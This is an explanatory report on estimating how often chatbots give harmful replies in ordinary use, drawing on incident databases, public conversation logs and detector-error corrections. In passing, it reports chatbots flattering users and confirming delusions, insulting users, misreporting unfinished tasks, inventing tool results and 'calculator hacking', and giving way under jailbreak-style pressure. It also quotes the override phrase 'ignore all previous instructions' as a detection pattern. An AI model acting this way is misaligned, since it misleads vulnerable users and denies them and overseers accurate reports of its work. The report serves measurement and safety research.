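# How often chatbots give harmful answers in ordinary use, as measured from conversation logs

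## What is being counted, and why anecdotes cannot give a rate

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People use them for help with homework, computer code, recipes, medical worries and loneliness. Chatbots sometimes give harmful replies, such as insults, unsafe medical advice or agreement with delusions. Someone who uses a chatbot for everyday purposes, without trying to provoke it, might reasonably want to know how often they will get such a reply.

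How often chatbots give harmful answers has to be expressed as a rate, which is the number of harmful replies divided by the total number of replies, conversations or users in the same period. The total matters because twelve harmful replies would be alarming out of a hundred but very rare out of a hundred million. Researchers call this rate the prevalence of the harm.

News stories supply only the numerator of a rate. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Dupré, July 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who took her own life. Even if the allegation is entirely true, we would still not know how many other people talked to ChatGPT about religion that year, or how it answered them.

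### Collections of incidents

Several groups gather such stories into databases. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from a community of contributors, mostly news articles. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news coverage. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reported 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor. Both cover AI of every kind, so an incident may involve a faked photograph or a car crash rather than a chatbot's reply.

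*RealHarm* is the closest thing to a casebook for chatbots alone. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) built it by reviewing more than 700 publicly reported incidents and keeping the 68 for which they could find credible evidence and enough of the actual conversation. The *RealHarm* website publishes them. In one, an AT&T customer-service bot asks a customer over and over to repeat a request. In another, Microsoft's Bing chatbot accuses a user of lying and wasting its time.

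Le Jeune and colleagues attributed 76% of the incidents in their RealHarm collection to flaws in the model and 15% to intentional abuse by users. These are shares of incidents that became public, so they don't show that users provoke only about one in seven of all harmful replies. RealHarm also looks at harm from the perspective of the company running the chatbot, and in almost 90% of cases that harm was damage to the company's reputation. A reply that hurt a user in private and embarrassed nobody was unlikely to be included. Le Jeune and colleagues say that RealHarm should not be treated as a quantitative benchmark.

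Every collection of this type filters incidents in the same way, which Mengesha and colleagues describe as a funnel. A harm is counted only if someone detects it, recognises AI as the cause, records it and passes the record on, and if the report then reaches the database and fits its definitions. A shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media gets through easily, while slow and subtle harm mostly does not. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) adds that the press favours surprising or controversial stories, and that the AI Incident Database draws almost entirely on reports in English. A company's fame also affects its count. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with companies' risk disclosures, reports that OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. The count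 alone cannot show whether this is because OpenAI's products are unusually dangerous, because a great many people use them, or because a great many journalists watch them.

A rising count of incidents also cannot show that chatbots are getting worse. Mengesha and colleagues studied one type of failure, in which a US user seeks support about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encourages the idea or fails to discourage it. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but only six of the twelve concerned individual people. Three described safety tests, and three were general stories about a pattern. The researchers estimate that, over the same two years, the number of conversations in which US users sought such support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and the number that went wrong rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The estimated failure rate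 therefore fell from 60% to about 33% while the number of database entries rose.

Those percentages are unreliable as absolute levels. Mengesha and colleagues took their failure rates from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports results on test conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to go wrong. OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic. The true number of failures is therefore probably well below 4 million, and even inferring a downward trend requires assuming that ordinary conversations improved roughly as much as the hard ones. Still, the example shows how a count and a rate can move in opposite directions.

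California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions, and it also has figures for the miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) could therefore use incidents per mile. For chatbots, there is no public register of harmful replies and no public total of conversations to compare it with.

### Which harms, and who would notice

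"Harmful" covers several quite different things, and it matters a good deal whether the person reading the reply can tell.

The easiest harmful answers to spot are toxic or sexual text and hostility towards the user, like Bing's outburst. Dangerous instructions, such as how to make a weapon, are also easy to spot, though the person who receives them has usually asked for them.

Bad advice is harder to detect, since a patient who asks about a drug dose, for example, often cannot check the answer. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians judged four chatbots' answers to 222 questions of the kind patients ask, and found between 21.6% (Claude) and 43.2% (Meta's Llama) of them problematic. These are rates, but the denominator is a set of questions that researchers put together, so they do not show that a fifth of the medical answers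 people get in daily life are problematic, let alone a fifth of all answers.

Users may even enjoy flattery that reinforces their false beliefs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million Claude conversations, looking among other things for replies that could distort a user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a supposed government plot. They found severe cases in 0.076% of conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to mislead users or take over their judgment got more thumbs-up than average. Most users who had visibly acted on a false belief went on believing it.

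The last kind is deception about the model's own work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 types of misbehaviour that OpenAI tracks in ChatGPT. These include claiming to have finished a task without doing so, inventing a tool's results, and "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. Users may not discover this kind of deception until later, if they discover it at all.

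So user complaints and ratings are a poor guide to the harms in the second half of this list, and somebody has to check the conversations themselves. Even that can fall short when the harm builds up gradually. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of talking to a companion chatbot on Character.AI. It points out that such a relationship can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold. A count of harmful replies could therefore be zero in such a case.

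### Asked for, or not

Harmful output is solicited if the user asked for it, whether openly or by a trick, and unsolicited if the user neither asked for it nor tried to produce it. Someone who never asks for vile or dangerous material wants to know how much is unsolicited, not the total amount.

If a man types "Write ten cruel jokes about my neighbour's weight" and the chatbot writes them, the harmful answer is solicited. An unsolicited one would be telling a woman who asks for help with a job application that she is too stupid to get the job. Some cases are harder to classify. A novelist might ask for a violent scene in a war story and get far more gore than the plot needed, so that she asked for violence but not for that much. A program that checks only the chatbot's words would mark the scene as violent whether or not she had asked for it, and two careful people reading the whole exchange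 might still disagree about whether it was solicited.

A real conversation can contain both output the user sought and output he didn't. In one of the longest conversations on the *RealHarm* website, a user coaxes Bing to describe its "shadow self" and asks it to be as unfiltered as possible. The chatbot produces a list of destructive acts, which the user had clearly been trying to get. Later it calls him pushy and manipulative and demands that he leave, which he had not requested.

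Flattery is harder to classify as solicited or unsolicited. Sharma and colleagues found that the users whose false beliefs Claude confirmed had mostly been seeking validation, with questions such as "am I crazy?" A person who asks whether strangers are following them presumably wants to know the truth, so a false "yes" is closer to bad advice than to a cruel joke the user requested. There is a good case for counting such answers as unsolicited, even though the users in a sense got what they asked for. Researchers who count them this way should say so.

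Published categories often don't separate solicited harm from unsolicited harm. Williams and colleagues define two of their 20 types as "complying with requests" about illegal or violent conduct, which makes them solicited by definition. Their harassment category covers abusive content aimed at any person or group, so it would include both the jokes about the neighbour and the insult to the job applicant. Tests in which someone keeps pushing for harmful content are even further from ordinary use. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a simulated user press three models over 101 turns, and the share of safe replies fell from at least 85% to between 15% and 44%.

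Solicited output can still be harmful. The neighbour may read the jokes, and a suicidal person who asks for a method may use it.

### Per reply, per conversation, per user

Even after harm is defined and the solicited cases are set apart, the rate depends on the choice of denominator. In an invented example, 200 people hold 1,000 conversations with a chatbot in one week. Each conversation contains ten replies, or assistant turns, for a total of 10,000. Ana asks for an explicit sexual story and gets nine replies that break the service's rules, all in one conversation. Ben gets one piece of dangerous medical advice in each of two conversations. Chloe asks about train times and gets an insult. The other 197 people get no harmful replies.

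| Unit | Total | With any harmful output | With unsolicited harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant turns | 10,000 | 12 (0.12%) | 3 (0.03%) |
| Conversations | 1,000 | 4 (0.4%) | 3 (0.3%) |
| Users | 200 | 3 (1.5%) | 2 (1%) |

All six figures in the table are correct, though the highest is fifty times the lowest. Leaving out Ana's story cuts the per-turn rate by three quarters but the per-user rate by only a third, because one long conversation can contain most of the harmful turns but counts as only one user.

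Calculating the rate in one row from the rate in another also requires knowing how the harmful replies cluster. If the same twelve replies had gone to twelve different people, the per-turn rate would still be 0.12%, but the per-user rate would be 6%. Over a month instead of a week, the per-turn rate would stay about the same, but the per-user rate would climb because each person would have more chances to receive a harmful reply.

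The choice of unit can make a problem look several times larger or smaller in real figures too. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. For signs of suicide risk, they were 0.15% and 0.05%, even though the message figure used a looser definition that included implicit signs. These figures describe the users' states and don't measure how often ChatGPT answered them badly.

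Everyday users want to know how likely they are to get a harmful answer this week or this year, which is the bottom row. Most published rates belong to the upper rows. Williams and colleagues count assistant turns, Sharma and colleagues count conversations, and *ShareChat* (2025), a public dataset of chatbot conversations, reports toxicity by turn and by conversation.

### Where a denominator can come from

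Three kinds of source provide more than anecdotes. Public datasets such as WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat contain real conversations that outside researchers can search for harmful replies, usually with automatic detectors that make mistakes. Developers' analyses cover production traffic, the conversations people have with a released chatbot, but outsiders generally see only the resulting percentages. In transparency reports, companies periodically describe how they enforce their rules and give totals such as the number of accounts they banned.

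## What the public conversation datasets contain

Two of the three public datasets, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each hold about a million conversations from 2023 and early 2024. The third, ShareChat, has only 142,808, but it runs to October 2025 and covers five commercial services. Automatic tools mark between about 2% and 7% of the chatbots' replies as toxic or otherwise unsafe, depending on the dataset and the detector. Someone who mostly asks for recipes and help with spreadsheets would probably find that surprisingly high, and could reasonably ask whose conversations the datasets contain.

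### How researchers obtained the conversations

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,039,785 conversations collected between April 9, 2023 and May 1, 2024. They came from 204,736 internet (IP) addresses, which give a rough count of people. The researchers put two chatbots, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models and small demonstration programs. Anyone could use them free and without an account, after agreeing on two successive screens that the researchers could collect and publish what they typed. GPT-3.5 handled about three quarters of the conversations. The United States had the most users, about a fifth of the total, followed by Russia and China.

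*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations collected between April and August 2023, from 210,479 IP addresses, on a website where people could try 25 language models. Visitors could talk to a single model or compare two side by side in a format called Chatbot Arena. The single-model chat began as a demonstration of an open model called Vicuna, and nearly half the conversations were with Vicuna's 13-billion-parameter version. The researchers regularly published rankings of the models to keep people coming back. This site was also free and required no registration, and visitors consented to publication by accepting the terms of use.

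ShareChat contains conversations that people had with ordinary chatbot products. Many chatbot services let users publish a conversation as a web link, and the ShareChat team searched the Internet Archive for such links and copied the pages. The conversations came from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok (from Elon Musk's xAI) and Perplexity, a search engine that answers in prose. ChatGPT supplied 102,740 of them and Claude only 946. The users did not expect researchers to read what they typed, and they chose afterwards which conversations to share.

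### What the detectors flagged

Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic detectors over WildChat. OpenAI's moderation classifier scores text for sexual content, harassment, hate, violence and self-harm, while Detoxify, an open-source program, scores it for toxic language. At least one of them flagged 10.46% of user messages and 6.58% of the chatbot's replies, though the two often flagged different messages.

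Of the user messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged, 88.51% were sexual. Violence, harassment, hate and self-harm each accounted for less than 1% of turns. The headline figure of 6.58% therefore probably consists largely of erotic writing, much of it requested, and is a poor measure of how often a chatbot insulted somebody or gave dangerous advice. Neither detector checks for bad medical advice, flattery or false claims of having finished a task, so a reply could be seriously harmful in any of those ways and not be flagged.

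For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues counted conversations instead of messages. They treated a conversation as unsafe if OpenAI's classifier flagged anything the user or the chatbot wrote. By this measure, 54,427 conversations, or about 5%, were unsafe. About 62% of these were flagged for sexual content and 39% for harassment, and some were flagged for both. The researchers expected the true number of harmful conversations to be higher, because they found many examples that the classifier had missed.

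*ShareChat* gives rates for each of its five services. In the table, the first figure in each cell comes from Detoxify and the second from OpenAI's classifier.

| Service | Conversations with any flagged message | Conversations with a flagged reply | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 3.9% / 3.0% | 0.7% / 2.2% | 0.5% / 1.8% |
| Claude | 11.1% / 7.7% | 4.8% / 5.2% | 6.4% / 3.1% |
| Gemini | 10.6% / 10.3% | 2.9% / 6.3% | 1.3% / 3.7% |
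| ChatGPT | 11.6% / 10.2% | 3.1% / 6.0% | 1.4% / 2.9% |
| Grok | 12.9% / 11.0% | 5.2% / 8.1% | 3.7% / 6.3% |

The first column includes flags on the user's words as well as the chatbot's. By that measure, 11% to 13% of Grok conversations were flagged, compared with 3% to 4% for Perplexity. Counting only what the chatbot wrote, Grok's figure falls to between 5% and 8%. The other services' figures also fall, by more than half with Detoxify and by roughly a quarter to two fifths with OpenAI's classifier.

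Perplexity has the lowest rate on every measure, which may have more to do with its users than with its safety. People use it as a search engine, and 63% of the requests to it in ShareChat were for information. Grok has the highest rate on five of the six measures. The exception is Detoxify's count of individual replies, where Claude is highest at 6.4%, compared with 3.7% for Grok. With OpenAI's classifier, Claude is third, behind Grok and Gemini.

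Claude's odd result probably comes from a very small number of people. Detoxify flagged a reply in about 45 of the 946 Claude conversations (4.8%). The share of replies flagged is higher than the share of conversations flagged, so the flagged replies must be concentrated in longer-than-average conversations. A few long role-plays in the Internet Archive could have given Claude the highest rate. The collection periods also differ between services, so comparing even the larger samples means comparing different years as well as different chatbots.

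### The same classifier, very different rates

Zhao and colleagues applied OpenAI's classifier to WildChat and several other collections. Using the same classifier on all of them makes the datasets easier to compare.

| Dataset | Who wrote the replies, and where | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on a free and anonymous website | 5.18% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (sample of 1,000) | 25 models, on a free website for comparing them | 4.12% |
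| Open Assistant | Volunteers playing the part of a chatbot | 0.45% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT, in conversations users chose to post | 0.28% |

Unlike the other datasets, Open Assistant contains replies written by people, who were trying to produce good examples for training chatbots. Its low rate of harmful replies is therefore not evidence of how chatbots behave.

The comparison between WildChat and ShareGPT is more informative because both contain replies from OpenAI models of roughly the same generation. WildChat's rate of unsafe replies is more than eighteen times as high, and the models alone probably don't account for this. The users behaved differently, since the same classifier flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and 0.16% in ShareGPT. ChatGPT's own website may also have handled sexual requests more strictly than the bare models that WildChat offered. A researcher would conclude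 that about one reply in 360 was unsafe using only ShareGPT, compared with one in 19 using only WildChat.

The gap between WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M is much less certain. The LMSYS figure comes from a sample of 1,000 and could easily be off by a percentage point in either direction, so the two datasets may not differ. The sample does seem to have been roughly typical. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenAI's classifier flagged 3.08% of user messages in their sample, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) found that it flagged 3.65% across all 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

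Users also chose to publish the conversations in ShareChat, but OpenAI's classifier flagged 3.2% of the replies, about eleven times the rate in ShareGPT. Shared conversations therefore don't always have low flag rates. ShareChat covers more services and later years, and its researchers collected any link they could find in a web archive, while ShareGPT was a website where people posted conversations they liked. OpenAI has also updated its classifier since 2023, so the same text might be classified differently today. We can't tell from the published rates how much each of these differences contributes.

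### Who ends up in a public dataset

Of the possible selection effects in WildChat, Zhao and colleagues worried most about anonymity. They suspected that a chatbot with no login attracts people who want to type things they would not type into an account in their name. People had also shared the link on several Reddit forums, whose members may be over-represented. If many of WildChat's visitors came to write erotica in private, we would expect a high rate of sexual content, and that rate would not apply to a student using ChatGPT for an essay.

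Free access also attracts a particular kind of user. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared an expanded version of WildChat with conversations from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's consumer chatbot, in 2024. By the end of the study period, 49% of Copilot conversations were simple factual look-ups, compared with 17% in WildChat. Requests to generate text made up 12% of Copilot conversations and 55% of WildChat's. Even WildChat's occasional users looked more like Copilot's heaviest users than like its casual ones. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat does not represent typical use. Copilot is only one product and has its own particular audience, but the difference is directly relevant to harm, because a piece of fiction offers far more opportunity for sexual or violent content than a factual question does.

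Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in WildChat's traffic where somebody had sent the same template repeatedly, for jobs such as translation, apparently using the free chatbot as a component in their own software rather than conversing with it. Zheng and colleagues suspected that scripts had also submitted some of the near-identical prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M. One person with a script can account for thousands of conversations, which can lower the flagged rate if the jobs are harmless or raise it if they are harmful.

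The users in LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly wanted to see what different models could do, and some wanted to see whether they could get answers the models were supposed to refuse. Zheng and colleagues published counts for seven of the models, which give the following rates.

| Model | Conversations | With a flagged user message | With a flagged reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 22.8% | 21.6% |
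| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 2.8% | 0.2% |

The two Vicuna models are larger and smaller versions of the same chatbot. Flagged replies were eight times as common with the larger one, most likely because users sent it flagged messages seven times as often. Users may have heard that it wrote better erotica, or a few people may have used it very heavily. The model also matters. Llama-2-13B-chat, which Meta had trained to refuse unsafe requests, received flagged messages nearly as often as Vicuna-13B did but produced a flagged reply in only about one conversation in 570.

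Because a bad chatbot might provoke abuse, Zeng and colleagues looked at each user's opening message, which comes before the model has written anything. The share of opening messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged for harassment or hate differed about fifteenfold between the most and least affected models, even after the researchers removed duplicates. In later messages the difference was less than sevenfold. They conclude that which users a model attracts explains most of the variation between models. They also warn against treating their rates as typical of released products, because the users were testing and comparing chatbots.

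Votes in Chatbot Arena also suggest that its visitors are unusual. *EvalTree* (2025), a study of language models' weaknesses, examined pairs of answers in which a later version of OpenAI's classifier flagged only one, often because the other was a refusal. Voters tended to prefer the flagged answer. An everyday user who asked an ordinary question and got an obscene reply would presumably prefer the unflagged one. The same classifier flagged 4.72% of the users' instructions in that collection.

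People's choices about which conversations to share could bias a dataset in either direction. *ShareChat* suggests that people hold back conversations they consider inappropriate, which would make the published ones cleaner than average. But people also have good reason to share an outrageous reply, such as an insult, and less reason to share an ordinary helpful one. They are probably least likely to share conversations about private distress, so a dataset of shared links could miss the most serious harms and over-count funny ones.

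People may also type different things when they know they are being recorded. ShareChat makes this criticism of datasets like WildChat, whose users had to agree to publication before they could start. The high rates of flagged content in WildChat suggest that many users felt anonymous enough to type what they wanted despite being recorded, although people with sensitive medical or personal questions may have gone elsewhere.

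Reweighting a dataset, for example by counting WildChat's cookery questions more heavily and its fiction less, may not be enough to correct for all this. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a program to guess which of seven datasets an English conversation came from, showing it only the user's side. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. When the choice was only between WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, it was right 79% of the time. Suh and Chang then selected conversations so that both datasets had the same mix of topics, tasks, kinds of follow-up and lengths, and accuracy fell only to 75%. So the users differ in ways that the usual categories miss. The experiment does not show that these differences affect how often users get harmful replies, but it would be unsafe to assume that they don't.

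### Old models and newer releases

WildChat's monthly figures show how quickly a rate can go out of date. In April and May 2023, the detectors flagged a larger share of the chatbot's replies than of the users' messages. After June, they flagged a larger share of the users' messages. The flagged share of replies fell sharply and kept falling, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an update OpenAI made to its models on June 27.

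That explanation is plausible, because a change in users alone would not obviously make replies cleaner relative to the messages that prompted them. But the free GPT-4 service also ran out of money and received no traffic from July to October 2023, which changed the mix of models, and perhaps of users, at almost the same time. The update was probably a large part of the cause, but the monthly totals aren't enough to determine how large.

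The 2023 and 2024 figures describe GPT-3.5, early versions of GPT-4 and open models such as Vicuna, which developers have long since replaced. If one update could noticeably change the rate within weeks, there is no reason to expect a rate from 2023 to hold in late 2026. The figures still show how much a measured rate depends on who is being measured.

An expanded release called WildChat-4.8M runs to July 2025, but it is less helpful than one would hope. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), which used it to build simulated users, reports that two newer models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, account for 90% of the dataset's conversations. The public version has 3.20 million conversations, after its makers removed 1.54 million toxic ones, about a third of the total.

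The one-third figure is a share of whole conversations, and a user's own words may be enough to class a conversation as toxic, so it does not measure the chance of getting a harmful reply. Repetition could also have inflated it. When the researchers building simulated users filtered the English part of the public version for repeated wording, they cut it from 1,016,665 conversations to 247,830. If the toxic part is similarly repetitive, a small number of people or scripts could have produced much of it. Hicke and Tomlinson thought the later traffic so unlike ordinary conversation that they left everything from September 2024 onwards out of their main analysis. A low rate of harmful replies in the public version would mostly reflect the removal of toxic conversations.

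Suh and Chang used one of Chatbot Arena's newer releases, which has about 140,000 conversations from 2025, but there appears to be no published toxicity rate for it. *Search Arena* (2025) contains 24,000 conversations with chatbots that can search the web. Its users' prompts were on average about a tenth as long as WildChat's, another sign of how much the setting changes what people type.

The most recent public figures come from *sharetrawl*, a dataset that extends ShareChat and adds new links every week. By September 2026 it had 244,484 published conversations from nine services, about 43% of them from 2026. Moderation classifiers score individual messages, and language models grade whole conversations. One model screens each conversation, and a stronger one scores the suspicious ones from 0 to 100. Conversations that score at least 50 are flagged, and 6.15% of all conversations were. Grok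 had one of the larger samples and the highest rate, at 10.37%. ChatGPT's rate was 4.13%, and Perplexity's was the lowest, at 2.28%.

The difference between that 6.15% and the 5% from LMSYS-Chat-1M doesn't show that chatbots have got slightly worse, because the graders in sharetrawl used different criteria. They marked 84% of the flagged conversations as containing misinformation, a category that OpenAI's classifier lacks, and only 13% as sexual. No human has checked the labels. Grok ranks at the top and Perplexity at the bottom, as in ShareChat, but nearly a third of the links came from ShareChat's list, so the agreement is weaker evidence than two separate samples would provide.

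## How detector errors distort the rate

The published rates for WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat are the share of messages that a program flagged as harmful. These programs miss some harmful messages and flag some harmless ones. When harmful replies are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct flags, so even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can produce a rate ten times too high.

### Why rare events are hard to count

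Recall is the share of harmful replies that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful.

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 replies are harmful, a true rate of 0.1%, and that a detector has 80% recall and 99% specificity.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 80 | 20 | 100 |
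| Harmless replies | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All replies | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

The detector flags 1.08% of replies, almost eleven times the true rate. Only 80 of the 1,079 flags are correct, so its precision is about 7%. If 10% of the replies were harmful, its precision would be 90%. Precision measured on one collection of conversations therefore may not hold for another where harm is rarer.

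Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests, and they often use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by writing the flagged rate as the sum of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

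true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.01079 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00079 / 0.79 = 0.1%, which is the true rate.

The correction works here because we know the specificity exactly. Assuming 98.9% instead of 99% would give an estimate of −0.03%, which is impossible, and assuming 99.1% would give 0.23%, more than twice the true rate. Recall matters much less, since assuming 60% instead of 80% only moves the estimate to 0.13%.

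Measuring a specificity of about 99% to within a tenth of a percentage point requires checking roughly 38,000 harmless replies by hand. Most validation studies are far smaller. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors gave 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could have been anything from zero to almost 10%. Most of that uncertainty arose because the test's specificity had been estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

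Researchers who get a negative estimate usually replace it with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different peer reviewers were similar, and measured its specificity as 96.8%. Whenever GPT-5.4 marked fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the corrected rate became zero. Such a zero means only that there were too few flags to distinguish from false alarms. Replacing negative estimates with zero also raises the average estimate. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found in simulations that the corrected rate was too high when the true rate was 5% or less and the specificity was 95% or less, mainly for this reason.

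Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. They show that misses and false alarms cancel out at one true rate, which is about 4.8% for the detector in the example. The uncorrected count is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above. Their formula for the margin of error also implies that, for a rare harm, people should spend nearly all their checking time on harmless replies, because uncertainty about specificity adds most to the margin.

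Very low recall causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that monitored chatbots handling customers' transactions. The monitor caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and in one batch it flagged nothing. No formula can recover a true rate from zero flags. A low flag rate is reassuring only if separate evidence shows that the detector rarely misses failures.

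### Detectors that disagree

In WildChat, Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user turns and OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. That is just over a third of the turns that at least one of them flagged. The overlap was about as low for the chatbots' replies, where Detoxify flagged 3.91%, OpenAI's classifier 5.18%, and both 2.50%.

Zhao and colleagues read examples that only one detector had flagged and found that most were toxic. This suggests that each detector missed many toxic examples. If all the flags on user turns were correct, OpenAI's classifier caught at most 58% of the toxic user turns, and less if both detectors missed some.

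Part of the disagreement comes from the cut-off researchers choose. Detoxify gives each message a score from 0 to 1, and Zhao and colleagues counted anything above 0.1 as toxic, a cut-off they set after initial experiments. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms, more misses and a lower published rate from the same conversations.

After noticing many misses in LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues tested a newer version of OpenAI's classifier on 110 messages that the previous version had not flagged. They labelled the messages by hand, and most were toxic. The newer version scored 0.36 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall. This is a poor score, but the researchers chose these messages because the previous version had failed on them, so the score can't be used to estimate what share of harmful messages the classifier missed in the whole dataset.

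A random sample gives a better idea of recall. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) took opening messages sent to the Vicuna chatbot in March and April 2023. They set aside those that an automatic tool scored as very unlikely to be toxic and labelled the rest by hand. About 7% of the 10,166 messages in the finished dataset were toxic. They then tested four existing detectors.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
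|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 84.3% | 11.7% |
| Perspective | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% |

Most of the messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged were toxic, but it missed nearly nine in ten toxic messages. Counting its flags would have given a toxicity rate of about 1% instead of 7%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would not have helped much with Perspective, a tool for moderating online comments, because Perspective's recall was so low that the formula's denominator would have been close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable then.

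Lin and colleagues attributed the poor results to differences between chatbot conversations and social media, where most toxicity detectors had been trained. People on social media state their views directly, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a toxic request can be politely worded. A small model that they trained on ToxicChat reached 75.9% precision and 68.7% recall. The figures for OpenAI's classifier are for its 2023 version, so they can't be used to correct a rate measured today. They also cover only users' messages, and a detector may do better or worse on replies.

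### What happens when someone checks the flags

Zeng and colleagues checked many flags in their audit of the English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They were studying users' hostility towards chatbots rather than harmful replies, but the same steps would work for replies.

They used two detectors. One searched for word patterns in eight categories, including insults, threats and attempts to override the chatbot's rules, such as "ignore all previous instructions". The other used the harassment and hate labels that OpenAI's classifier had already given each message. Agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa (κ), was 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

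Of the 1.5 million user turns, 3.00% were flagged by at least one detector. The researchers then had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read samples of the flagged turns and judge which were actually mistreatment of the chatbot. Weighting the flags by the share that passed this check lowers the rate, as the table shows.

| Flagged by | User turns | Share judged correct | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
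| Word patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,300 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,100 |
| OpenAI's labels only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,100 |
| Total | 44,999 (3.00%) | | 13,500 (0.90%) |

Correcting for detector errors removes more than two thirds of the raw rate. The word patterns varied widely in accuracy. For overriding the rules, 82% of the flags were judged correct, but for identity hate, only 1 of the 76 sampled flags was. The messages that only OpenAI's classifier flagged were mostly requests for toxic material, such as racist jokes, and few were attacks on the chatbot. Even the messages that both detectors flagged were usually erotica or role-play full of swearing.

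The 0.90% figure depends on labels from another language model. To test them, one of the researchers relabelled 107 items without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets matched on 83% to 100% of items, depending on the task. But profanity was the only word-pattern category in the test, so nobody checked the model's labels for sexual coercion or attempts to override the rules, which make up most of the corrected total.

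Checking flagged turns can reveal false alarms but not missed cases, so the same researcher also read 29 turns that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four (13.8%). The detectors therefore missed some cases, and the 0.90% of user turns in which they found mistreatment should not be read as the total. If the 13.8% share held for all unflagged turns, the detectors would have missed mistreatment in about 13% of user turns, but the 29 turns are too few to support that estimate and came from a small part of the dataset.

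A check of this size would be useless for a rarer harm. In the invented example at the start of this section, the detector missed 20 harmful replies among 98,921 unflagged ones. Somebody who read 1,000 of the unflagged replies at random would most likely find no harmful ones and might wrongly conclude that the detector misses nothing.

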